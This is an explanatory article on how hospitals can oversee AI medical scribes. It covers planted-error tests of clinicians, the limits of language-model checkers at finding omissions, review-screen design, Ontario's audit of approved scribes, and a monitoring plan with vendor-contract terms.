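Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an organisation could reuse the data to judge performance. Clinicians are more likely to accept the tests if the hospital settles the consequences of a poor result before testing starts. They may also resent an employer that adds errors to software it bought to save them time. The extra work should be modest. Six planted errors a month would take six minutes if each took one minute to correct and confirm.

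Feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues caution that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake threat. Similarly, a doctor who signs a note and sees no message about a planted error might conclude that the note is correct. Doctors who find a planted error also need to read the rest of the note, because it may contain a real error made by the scribe.

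### How many planted errors a fair score needs

Ten planted errors are too few to judge one clinician by, just as ten errors were in the paired audit. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, is

interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share corrected, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

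| Planted errors | Corrected | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |

Ranking doctors on ten planted errors each would be misleading. If 20 doctors all have a true catch rate of 60%, on average one of them will correct three or fewer of their ten errors and another will correct nine or ten. A manager would see a large gap between two equally careful doctors. Ten errors can also hide real differences, because a doctor who catches 60% of errors will score at least as well as one who catches 80% about 22% of the time.

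The airport data give an idea of how many tests individual scores require. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person tested, which took an average of 214 tests per screener. Reaching 0.7 took 125. They found that reliability followed the Spearman–Brown formula,

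new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is how many times longer the new one is. Starting from 0.7 with 125 tests, ten tests would have a reliability of only about 0.16, so most of the variation in scores would be chance.

A doctor who signs 200 notes a month would need about three years to reach 214 tests if 3% of drafts contained a planted error, and about nine years at 1%. The doctor, the scribe and the typical errors could all change in that time. Doctors might need fewer tests than screeners if catch rates vary more among doctors than among screeners, but nobody has measured that.

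A department can get useful results much sooner by pooling them across doctors. With 100 doctors, one planted error each gives 100 observations, and no doctor receives a score that a manager could mistake for a meaningful one. Repeating this every six months would usually be enough to detect the fall from 60% to 40% considered earlier, as long as the planted errors stayed equally difficult. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 390 tests in each period.

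## Sharing the checking with software and a better review screen

Audits and planted errors can show that clinicians miss serious errors, but they don't make the next draft easier to check. A software checker might, because it can run on every draft before the clinician signs. The checker is usually a second language model. It receives the transcript, the draft and instructions about what counts as an error, and returns a verdict, a score or a list of doubtful statements.

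A model can check a statement in the draft by looking it up in the transcript. If the draft says 50 mg, the model can search for the dose and find that the doctor said 5 mg. If the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, there is no false statement to look up, so the model has to work out from the transcript what a complete note would contain. Some checkers don't attempt this. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, published the instructions for a checker the company uses in production, which include the line "Omissions are NOT errors."

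### Eight checkers and one missing fact

Fox and colleagues measured the difference in their August 2026 omission study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took transcripts of 112 simulated consultations, listed the important facts in each, and repaired a note until it contained all of them. They then made 293 copies that each lacked one fact and 202 that each had one thing added or altered. Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes often repeat facts. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a later check. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

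The eight checkers combined three choices. The instructions asked about unsupported statements only, or about missing information too. The model gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it once, or ran it eight times and combined the answers. They then compared its results for each flawed note and the clean version:

paired score = (pairs in which the flawed note did worse + half the ties) / all pairs

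A perfect checker would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Here are four of the eight:

| What the checker looked for | Answer | Runs | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Unsupported statements and omissions | Yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Unsupported statements | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Unsupported statements and omissions | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

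Across all eight, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even the best checker was not much better than chance at telling which of two notes lacked a fact.

A clinic has only one version of each note, which makes the task harder. The checker in the last row flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Two others flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

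Rewording the instructions helped little. Telling the company's own checker to report significant omissions raised its paired score from 0.52 to 0.56. Using more computing to let the model reason before answering helped more. All eight checkers used the same model without this reasoning, and turning it on raised one checker's score on a subset of the omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A model from Google's Gemini family scored 0.68 on omissions and flagged about 20% of the notes that had an omission, against 2% of the complete notes. Newer models may well do better, but both the reasoning checker and the Gemini model were still far better at finding added or altered content than omissions.

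People may not have the same weakness. In the planted-error experiment by Biro and colleagues, which used AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of each kind of error.

### Listing the facts first

Checkers find more omissions when they start with a list of what the note should contain. Fox and colleagues built one that works in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. There were about 39 per consultation.
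2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each remaining fact.
3. A model decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

For the woman with the cough, the open question "is anything missing?" becomes "does the note record a penicillin allergy?", which the model can check against the text of the note.

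The last step, flagging a note if any critical fact is missing, caught more of the notes with omissions than flagging notes whose share of listed facts fell below a threshold. On a subset of the notes, it caught 20.6% of those with an omission, compared with 7.6% for the threshold, at the same 2.1% rate of false alarms. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the share.

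On the full set, this checker flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions. A cheaper version put the instructions to list and check the facts into a single prompt and let the model reason first. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes, and it caught 58.9% of the critical omissions. It cost about 5 cents a note, while the four-step checker cost 45 cents. The four-step checker names the missing fact, but the single-prompt version returns only a score, so the doctor has to search the note for the problem.

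Both versions missed nearly all the omissions in which a fact was absent from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The four-step checker caught none of these 57 omissions, and the single prompt caught 4. The fact nearly always appeared under a different heading. If a note describes the penicillin rash in the history but leaves the allergy section blank, a colleague who opens only the allergy section will miss it.

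The four-step checker is also poor at finding false statements, with a paired score of 0.66 for added or altered content. An invented drug doesn't remove anything from the list of facts, so a clinic would need a second checker to look for it.

### False alarms on commercial scribes' notes

Each test note had one flaw, so the set was more uniform than what scribes produce. Fox and colleagues therefore also ran three checkers on 261 notes from their census of three commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

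| Checker | Flagged, of notes with a verified omission | Flagged, of notes with no verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Four-step fact list | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, stricter threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |

Both fact-listing checkers caught more omissions than before, but their false-alarm rates rose at least sevenfold. Some of these "false" alarms may be correct, because the panel was strict and could have missed or rejected real omissions. When the four-step checker flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified that omission in 34 of 45 cases, according to a rough automated match.

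Suppose a doctor signs 200 notes a month and 31 of them have an omission, the same share as in the census. At the rates in the table, the four-step checker would flag about 54 notes, of which 16 would have an omission. The single prompt with the stricter threshold would flag about 19, of which 10 would have one. The single prompt would waste less of the doctor's time on false alarms, but it would miss two thirds of the omissions. It could perform worse in practice, because the researchers chose the stricter threshold using the same notes they tested it on.

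The original threshold also gave false-alarm rates between 30% and 71% for the three scribe products, so a hospital can't assume that a threshold that works for one will suit another.

### Flagging sentences instead of whole notes

Bedi and colleagues designed CARE to mark statements in the summary that seem to lack support, and important passages in the source that the summary seems to leave out. A language model rates each sentence five times, and the software flags sentences whose average rating is beyond a threshold.

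They set the threshold using documents in which the errors are already known. For unsupported statements, the threshold has to satisfy

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *n* is the number of these documents, *R* is the share of them with at least one unsupported sentence that the software fails to flag, and *α* is the highest share the hospital will accept. With 100 documents and a limit of 15%, at most 14 of them can have an unflagged error. The limit then holds on average for new documents, provided that they resemble the old ones.

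With a 15% limit, CARE flagged about 14% of the sentences in visit summaries and 29% of the sentences in the transcripts. It caught 88% of the unsupported statements and 89% of the omissions, according to labels from a stronger model. These figures look much better than those of the fact-listing checkers, but people using CARE also have to read far more. In one visit, by a man with heart failure, it flagged 6 of the 38 conversation turns, and only two were real omissions. One omission was that he had no vision problems after cataract surgery.

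The three clinicians who found 50.4% of omissions unaided also reviewed documents with an earlier version of these flags in the same experiment. Together, the clinicians and the flags covered 79.0% of omissions, and the reviews still took about 11 minutes. But the 79.0% includes every omission that the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3%, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance.

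The flags may not have improved the finished summaries. By an automated count, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without them. Fewer than one in five omission flags pointed to a real omission, so the clinicians had good reason to ignore many of them. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and one reported rewriting most summaries from scratch anyway.

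### Comparing several transcripts

Software that checks a note against the transcript can't detect a mistake that appears in both, and neither can an auditor who has only the transcript. Running several speech recognition systems on the same recording can expose some of these mistakes, because the systems often get different words wrong.

In *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) used eight systems to transcribe 50 clips from medical teaching videos on YouTube, about eight hours in total. Their software lined up the transcripts and counted how many systems agreed on each word. To find the actual errors, a biomedical engineer listened to the recordings and wrote a corrected transcript.

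| Systems that agreed | Share of all words | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 71.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 to 6 | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| 0 to 3 | 2.8% | 56.3% |

Flagging every word on which six or fewer systems agreed would cover 28.6% of the words and catch 93.7% of the errors. But about four in five flags would be false alarms, and a typical ten-minute clip would have roughly 450 flagged words. Flagging only the words on which three or fewer agreed would reduce that to about 44 but catch only about a quarter of the errors.

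Some false alarms probably came from the choice of systems. Three of the eight matched the consensus on only 72% to 77% of words, while the others matched it on more than 91%. The software could therefore flag a word just because two weak systems got it wrong. A scribe could flag only the drug names, doses and diagnoses that reach the note, which should leave far fewer words to check, though the researchers did not test this.

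All eight systems can agree on a wrong word, as they did in 78 of the 4,914 errors (1.6%). The speakers in the videos were giving prepared talks alone. In a consultation with background noise and people interrupting each other, the systems would probably disagree more often, so the doctor would have more to check.

### Source links and confirmation steps

A review screen can make checking quicker even if it doesn't detect errors. The simplest way is to show the transcript beside the draft. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a screen like this for doctors who oversee an AI system that interviews patients. Primary care doctors had asked for a way to see the original conversation and edit the note.

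Linking each statement to its source saves the doctor from searching the transcript. Clicking "continue metformin" could bring up the passage where the doctor said it, or play that part of the recording. The recording is the better source for drug names. If the software can't find a source, the AI may have made the statement up.

Links from the note don't help reviewers find omissions, because omitted information has no sentence to click on. To help with omissions, the screen has to mark parts of the conversation that the note doesn't use, as CARE does.

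A link can also make a wrong statement look well supported. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that tie parts of a model's answer to facts in the question. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. The highlights tended to make the students believe the answers, which helps only when the answers are right.

Showing people contradictions in an AI's output may be safer than showing them support for it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, and it suggests detecting and highlighting inconsistencies automatically. In a clinical note, the software could highlight a drug dose listed as 5 mg in the history and 50 mg in the plan.

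Highlighting every drug, dose and allergy is easier still, because the software only has to recognise the type of information. The highlights would draw a hurried doctor's eye to where a mistake can do the most harm. A stricter screen would block the signature until the doctor has confirmed each of these items. Karbalaie and colleagues cite a policy analysis that calls for disabling auto-accept features and requiring active review of diagnoses and billing elements. Confirming five items per note, at three seconds each, would take a doctor who sees 20 patients a day about five minutes a day.

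However, a doctor who would have skimmed past "no known drug allergies" can as easily click "confirm" next to it. The screen could instead ask the doctor to enter the patient's allergies before it shows the draft's version. The doctor would have to recall the answer, and the question would appear even if the draft had no allergy line. This takes longer, so a clinic might use it only for allergies and new prescriptions. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking first catches more errors than a simple confirmation in a working AI scribe.

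### Where doctors look when advice is unsafe

Extra information on the screen helps only if doctors use it when something is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. In each scenario, the doctor examined a mannequin and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately unsafe, and could change the doses. The recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, such as which patient data had influenced it most.

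Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The researchers attribute nearly all of this difference to the recommendation itself. The doctors looked at the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The doctors evidently paid more attention to unsafe advice, but they did not clearly turn to the explanations to find out what was wrong with it.

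Source links might work better, because they show the doctor what the patient said rather than how a model reached its advice. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each kind of explanation were unrelated to how often they looked at it. A hospital choosing a review screen should therefore test whether doctors catch more planted errors with it, as well as asking whether they like it.

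### Whether people still read unflagged text

Checking software could make review worse if doctors read only what it flags. The most direct evidence comes from a 2008 dictation experiment by Vertanen and Kristensson, in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*. Sixteen people dictated short paragraphs and then clicked on the recognition errors. In half the trials, the software underlined words it had probably got wrong.

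| | Errors caught without underlining | Errors caught with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the software could identify as doubtful | 81% | 92% |
| Errors it could not identify | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

People caught more of the underlined errors but seem to have missed more of the errors that weren't underlined, so underlining made little difference overall. The drop from 82% to 71% was not statistically significant. Finding a wrong word in a 20-word paragraph is also much easier than checking a clinical note.

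If the drop is real, a checker has to be fairly good before it helps at all. When the software flags a share *q* of the errors,

overall catch rate = *q* × 92% + (1 − *q*) × 71%

This exceeds the original 81% only if *q* is above about 48%. The overall catch rate would fall to 76% with a checker that flags 25% of errors, about the share of omissions that the four-step checker caught in the constructed notes, and rise to 88% with one that flags 80%. Clinicians probably start from a much lower catch rate, so the break-even point for notes could be quite different.

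The drop was larger in the breast-screening study described earlier, when the AI failed to flag a cancer. In the CARE experiment, by contrast, clinicians found about half of the omissions that the software had not flagged, much the same share as clinicians found without any flags. The flags covered 56.7% of all omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3% themselves. They also edited unsupported sentences about as often when the software had not flagged them (58%) as when it had (51%).

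But the clinicians in the CARE experiment had instructions to look for omissions and spent 11 minutes on each document. A doctor with one minute per note has a much stronger reason to read only the flags. A clinic could reduce this risk by showing the flags only after the doctor has finished editing, though doctors would then have to look at some notes twice. It could also plant errors in passages that the checker doesn't flag and see whether doctors catch fewer of them once they start using the checker.

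### Errors that still need the clinician's memory

Even a perfect comparison of the note with the recording would leave some errors for the clinician to find:

| Problem in the draft | What software can do | What the clinician has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| A drug nobody mentioned | Show that the transcript contains no source for it | Usually nothing |
| A missing allergy that the patient mentioned | Find it in some cases | What the patient said |
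| A drug name that every system misheard | Compare it with the patient's medication list | Which drug they discussed |
| A dose the doctor misspoke | Flag it if it is implausible | Which dose they intended |
| A chest finding nobody said aloud | Detect that an examination probably took place | What they heard |

The clinician also has to judge whether a missing detail matters and whether the note conveys the right degree of certainty. A doctor who told an anxious patient "it's probably nothing" may have been more worried than the transcript suggests.

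Software can sometimes detect that information is missing without being able to supply it. When the doctor examined the woman with the cough, the microphone may have picked up "let me listen to your chest" and then silence. The scribe could leave that line of the note blank rather than write "chest clear", and prompt the doctor to enter what they heard, preferably before the next patient comes in.

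## Running the oversight after launch

Charts, audits and software checkers protect patients only if somebody looks at the results and has the authority to act on them. Published evaluations of scribes offer little guidance on organising this. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, reviewed six evaluations from real clinics, and none had assessed automation bias. A health system therefore has to decide for itself who watches the figures, which results need a closer look, and how many hours to spend on this work.

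### What Ontario's auditor and England's patient watchdog found

Health systems still need these checks when a public body has approved the scribe. Supply Ontario, a provincial agency, tested scribes before approving 20 vendors. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

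Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Vendors also produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and submitting the best result.

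Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors arose in testing, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Two recordings per product can't show how often errors reach real records, but the agency approved these products after seeing the errors, so patients depend on doctors to catch similar ones. Doctors had guidelines to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended making this confirmation compulsory. Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether future contracts could include such a requirement, but it rejected the advice to give accuracy more weight.

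The Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. An AI scribe may be updated many times in that period, so hospitals need faster checks of their own.

In a poll of 4,039 adults commissioned by Healthwatch England in April 2026, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of them probably saw a clinician who didn't use one, but patients who don't know that software drafted their note have less reason to read it closely. One patient with a communication disability read their AI-generated notes in the NHS app and found that they did not match what the patient had meant to say.

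Healthwatch wants services to tell patients whom to contact about an error and regulators to agree on how staff should check summaries. It also says it is unclear whether AI scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes. The Next Web reports that 27 scribes are in use in the English health service, so a single national test result would soon be out of date.

### Existing programmes

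The most complete account of continuous oversight comes from a vendor, Canvas Medical, a US maker of electronic record software. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company manages its scribe, Hyperscribe. Clinicians send comments from inside the software. Engineers use logs of every processing stage to find where an error arose, change that stage, and run the new version on 823 stored cases before releasing it.

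One clinician commented that the draft had attributed the psychiatric problems of a patient's father to the patient. The engineers found that their instructions for telling speakers apart were vague. They rewrote the instructions and switched to a better speech recognition supplier. After that, they received only two more comments about misattribution.

Before new versions could be scored automatically, 20 clinicians wrote down what a good note should contain for each stored case. They spent 919 hours on this, including training, with a median of 18 minutes per case. Generating and scoring the notes cost about $3,600 per version. Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to 95%. Almost all of the improvement came in one step, when the team switched to newer language models.

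Between September and December 2025, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, though there were only 107 comments, from early users. The fall may be evidence that the programme works, as Shah and colleagues argue, but it could also mean that clinicians were noticing fewer of the errors. The programme monitors the software closely but doesn't measure how many errors clinicians miss.

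Ekstrom proposes lighter checks that clinicians can do themselves. For one note in 20, the clinician writes a brief version before reading the AI draft, then compares the two. A doctor who signs 200 notes a month would do this ten times, or for half an hour in total if each brief version takes three minutes. This should expose omissions well, but it can't measure ordinary review, since a doctor who has just written their own version will read the draft unusually well. Ekstrom also suggests that small practices send anonymised notes to a shared panel of trained reviewers, because no small practice could collect enough errors on its own.

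Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) interviewed 45 people involved in an ambient scribe pilot in the English Midlands, including clinicians, secretaries, managers and vendors, for *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. Clinicians wanted to adjust the instructions that shape their notes, but the organisation had to approve every change and the supplier had to test it, and many found the delays frustrating. Without these checks, though, each clinician could end up with a scribe that was set up differently, and an auditor could not tell whether a change in the notes came from the clinician's reviewing or from their settings. One manager suggested two or three approved templates per specialty, with limited room for local changes.

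Medical secretaries also restructured notes and filled gaps. If an editing log doesn't record who made each change, reviewers could mistake a secretary's corrections for a doctor's. Some clinicians used a separate phone app and pasted its text into the record, and several used products they had acquired for private practice. A health system has to find out which AI scribes its staff use before it can monitor how they use them. The researchers returned to users about a month after the start, too soon to see whether clinicians checked notes less carefully over time.

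### A plan for 300 clinicians

Here is how a health system might combine the checks. Suppose its 300 clinicians each sign 200 notes a month, for a total of 60,000. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch the error in 60% of those drafts, 2% of signed notes still contain one.

The health system appoints a safety lead, a clinician who can pause the scribe in one department or everywhere. An analyst produces the monthly figures, two part-time auditors compare notes with recordings, and each department's lead talks to its clinicians.

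| What the team watches | How often | Trigger for a closer look | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinician's unedited share | Monthly | Outside the clinician's own control limits | Department lead |
| Notes signed too quickly to have been read | Monthly | More than 10% of a clinician's notes | Department lead |
| The same change in several clinicians | Monthly | Three in one specialty, or five overall | Safety lead, with the vendor |
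| Error reports from staff and patients | Weekly | One dangerous error, or three similar ones | Safety lead |
| Serious errors in a random sample of signed notes | Quarterly | Eight or more in 180 notes | Safety lead, who tells the board |
| Planted errors in simulated visits | Every six months | Clinicians catch fewer than 50 of 100 | Safety lead |

These thresholds are illustrative, and a real health system should adjust them after its first few months. The control limits alone would produce about one false alarm a month across 300 clinicians, which the team can handle.

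The auditors' work would take about 34 hours a month:

| Work | Notes a month | Minutes per note | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired audit of randomly chosen visits | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Closer looks, ten notes each | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Second auditor repeats part of the random sample | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| Tracing and correcting errors found | 4 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | | | 34 |

At an assumed 20 minutes per note, this work would take 408 hours a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job. Hyperscribe's clinicians took about that long to read a transcript, compare several drafts and write their criteria. The simulated visits would take another 67 hours of clinicians' time a year. Neither figure includes the actors' or the analyst's time.

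If 2% of signed notes contain a serious error, the auditors should find three or four in a quarterly sample of 180. They would find eight or more in only about 3% of quarters, so a result that high deserves attention. But the audit is slow to detect a moderate decline in how carefully clinicians review notes. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the auditors would have a little over a 40% chance of finding eight or more in any one quarter, and about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in six months.

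The random audit also gives only a rough estimate of how often clinicians catch serious errors. A year's 720 notes would include about 36 drafts with a serious error. If clinicians corrected 22 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 45% to 75%. The simulated visits help because they include 100 planted errors. If the catch rate in these visits fell from 60% to 40%, clinicians would almost certainly catch fewer than 50 of the planted errors. However, clinicians could keep doing well in these tests while skimming their ordinary notes.

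A closer look requires the recordings. If the hospital keeps a random 2% of them, a clinician who crosses a limit will have only about four from that month. The hospital could keep more of that clinician's recordings the next month. Ten notes are too few to measure a catch rate, but they can help explain why the figures changed.

### Causes outside the clinician

Take the doctor whose unedited share jumped from 15% to 30% in March. Her department lead should not start by asking whether she has stopped reading. In *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, Biro and colleagues separate problems in the AI model, in the review screen and in the surrounding work, because the same inaccurate note could come from any of them. The team can go through the possible causes in an order that leaves her own habits until last:

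1. **The records.** The analyst checks that the log covers both the phone app and the web page, and that a secretary hasn't started or stopped editing her notes.
2. **The software.** If the jump began on the day of an update and colleagues show it too, the safety lead runs stored test visits through the old and new versions. If the new drafts are better, the hospital resets its baseline. If they are worse, it asks the vendor to restore the old version.
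3. **The specialty.** The scribe may produce thin or confused drafts for one kind of clinic. The hospital can change the template, limit the scribe to the history, or withdraw it from that clinic.
4. **The schedule.** If she has had two extra patients per session since February and now signs her notes at ten at night, she needs fewer patients or protected time.
5. **Her own reviewing.** If the other causes don't fit, the lead shows her the errors she missed, listens to her explanation and offers a simulated visit. If little changes, she can go back to typing her notes for a while.

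Mental health clinics deserve early attention at the third step. Most products Ontario approved missed mental health details, and Hyperscribe's reviewers needed more time for long, conversational behavioural health visits than for other cases.

Some errors can't wait for this process. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which one patient's data contaminated another's, the root cause was unclear, and the investigation was lengthy. A safety lead who sees that should pause the scribe before investigating. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) recommends setting criteria for expansion or withdrawal in advance. Without them, a popular tool is much harder to withdraw once 300 people rely on it.

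### Discipline or learning

Clinicians and managers may disagree about whether a hospital can use these results to discipline someone. One argument for using them only for learning is that a doctor who expects punishment for a bad score has a reason to make cosmetic edits and stop reporting errors, which makes the data less reliable. Individual scores are also too imprecise to be a fair basis for discipline, and a bad score may be caused by a software update or an overfull clinic.

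The argument for allowing discipline is that other people rely on the doctor's signature. If a doctor keeps signing notes unread after several conversations about it, and the hospital still treats this as a learning process, patients bear the risk.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the hospital distinguishes missing an error from not reading the note. Even trained annotators miss some errors, so punishing doctors for every miss would mean punishing them for normal human performance. Reading the note is a choice, at least for a doctor with enough time, and the hospital can use a complete log to tell when someone signed too quickly to have read it.

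The compulsory confirmation recommended in Ontario would make this distinction clearer. A doctor who confirms five seconds after opening a long note, without having read it elsewhere, has made a false statement. But the confirmation would do little to show that other doctors read carefully.

A sensible rule would keep the results of audits and planted-error tests between the clinician and the safety team. The hospital would start a conduct process only if a clinician repeatedly signed notes without reading them, and only after it had ruled out faulty logs and excessive workload and given a clear warning. It should put this rule in writing before the first audit.

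A harder case is a doctor who reads every note carefully but still misses far more errors than colleagues do. This isn't misconduct, but the missed errors are no less dangerous to patients, so the doctor may have to go back to typing notes. That will probably feel like a punishment, even if the hospital doesn't intend it as one.

### Where the saved time goes

Clinicians can review notes carefully only if they have some of the time the AI scribe saves to do it. The best evidence on this is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), which compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, across five US academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. They also saw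 0.49 more patients a week. Their time in the record outside working hours did not change significantly.

Careful review can take up all the time that the scribe saves. A doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours and spends one more minute reviewing each draft would use 20 minutes, which is more than the average saving in documentation time. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes, so they would still save about seven minutes after the extra review.

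None of the five health systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe, but visits still rose slightly, by about half a visit a week. Clinicians with a scribe saw about 27 patients a week. If each visit lasts half an hour, that is 13.5 hours of care, over which they would save about 23 minutes in the record. The extra half visit would take about 15 minutes, or roughly two thirds of the time saved. This rough estimate doesn't prove that clinics turned saved time into appointments, because some of the new visits may have filled slots that would otherwise have been empty.

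Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure what clinicians did with the time. They suggest some of it may have gone to reading notes for accuracy, answering patients' messages or reviewing test results. Clinicians mostly chose whether to have a scribe, so differences between those who had one and those who didn't might also explain part of the result.

In the Midlands pilot, Cresswell and colleagues found that the time clinicians and secretaries spent correcting and restructuring notes offset the expected time savings. One GP said it took five minutes to read the AI's account of a patient's last visit, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. If a manager had already booked appointments into the time the AI was expected to save, these clinicians would have been worse off than before.

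Haimovich and Fazel advise against automatically turning saved time into appointments before the service understands the effect on workload and safety. A clinic could follow this advice by reserving ten of the 16 minutes saved for review. For a doctor with 20 patients, that adds half a minute per note, which is enough to check the allergies and new prescriptions.

Revenue from the extra visits could also pay for the audits. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that each clinician with a scribe brought in an extra $167 a month at Medicare rates. For 300 clinicians, that is about $600,000 a year before subtracting the cost of the scribes. If auditors cost $150 an hour, the plan's 408 hours would cost about $61,000, roughly a tenth of the extra revenue.

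### What to ask for in the vendor contract

A hospital can't run this plan if the vendor keeps the data. Some vendors in the multisite study could not report how often each clinician used the scribe, and usage data were missing for 452 of the 1,809 clinicians who had one. The UC Davis pilot had a similar gap in its vendor's editing data.

The contract should give the hospital:

- the untouched draft of every note, with the time the software produced it
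- recordings and transcripts of the sampled visits, for as long as the audit needs them
- a log of who opened, edited and signed each note, on every device
- the version of the speech recognition software, language model and instructions behind each draft
- notice before an update, and a way to run stored visits through the new version first

Hospitals often overlook version details. A vendor may build its scribe on another company's language model, so the drafts can change even if the vendor hasn't changed its own software. Hyperscribe's largest improvement came from changing the model, and a worse model could lower quality just as abruptly. Biro and colleagues say vendors are best placed to identify the model they use but vary widely in how much they disclose. Ekstrom wants regulators to require vendors to report model updates and any change in performance that follows.

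Testing an update need not be expensive. At 18 minutes per visit, clinicians would need 15 hours to write down what the notes for 50 stored visits should contain. After that, generating and scoring the notes for each new version would cost about $220 at Hyperscribe's rates. Test cases written by AI are cheaper, but they may be easier than real visits. Hyperscribe's reviewers recognized 86% of the artificial cases as artificial, often because the speakers took turns too neatly.

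A hospital should also be able to verify what the vendor tells it. In *If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate, 2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on vendor information without independent verification was a more important finding in Ontario than hallucinations. Hospitals should be equally cautious about a vendor's own dashboard of "review quality".

Small customers may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. Cresswell and colleagues recommend short licences for a limited number of users, which at least let a hospital leave if the vendor won't share its data.

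### Correcting errors that have already spread

When an auditor or patient finds an error in a signed note, correcting that note may not be enough. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) lists other places the information may have reached, including later notes, referrals, handoffs, orders, patient instructions, registries and AI summaries. For each, it suggests asking whether the information was correct when somebody reused it, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected care.

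Suppose the woman with the penicillin rash reads her record six months after her visit and sees "no known drug allergies". Her doctor confirms the mistake and adds a dated correction, leaving the original wording visible so that later readers can understand decisions based on it. The safety team then has to find where else the error has spread. The hospital's allergy list may be wrong, a surgeon at another hospital may have received a referral letter with the same error, and her pharmacy may have no record of the allergy. The team corrects what it can and contacts everyone who received the false information. It also checks whether anyone has prescribed her a penicillin since.

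The team should look at her record again a few weeks later, in case an AI summary of an uncorrected letter has brought the false statement back.

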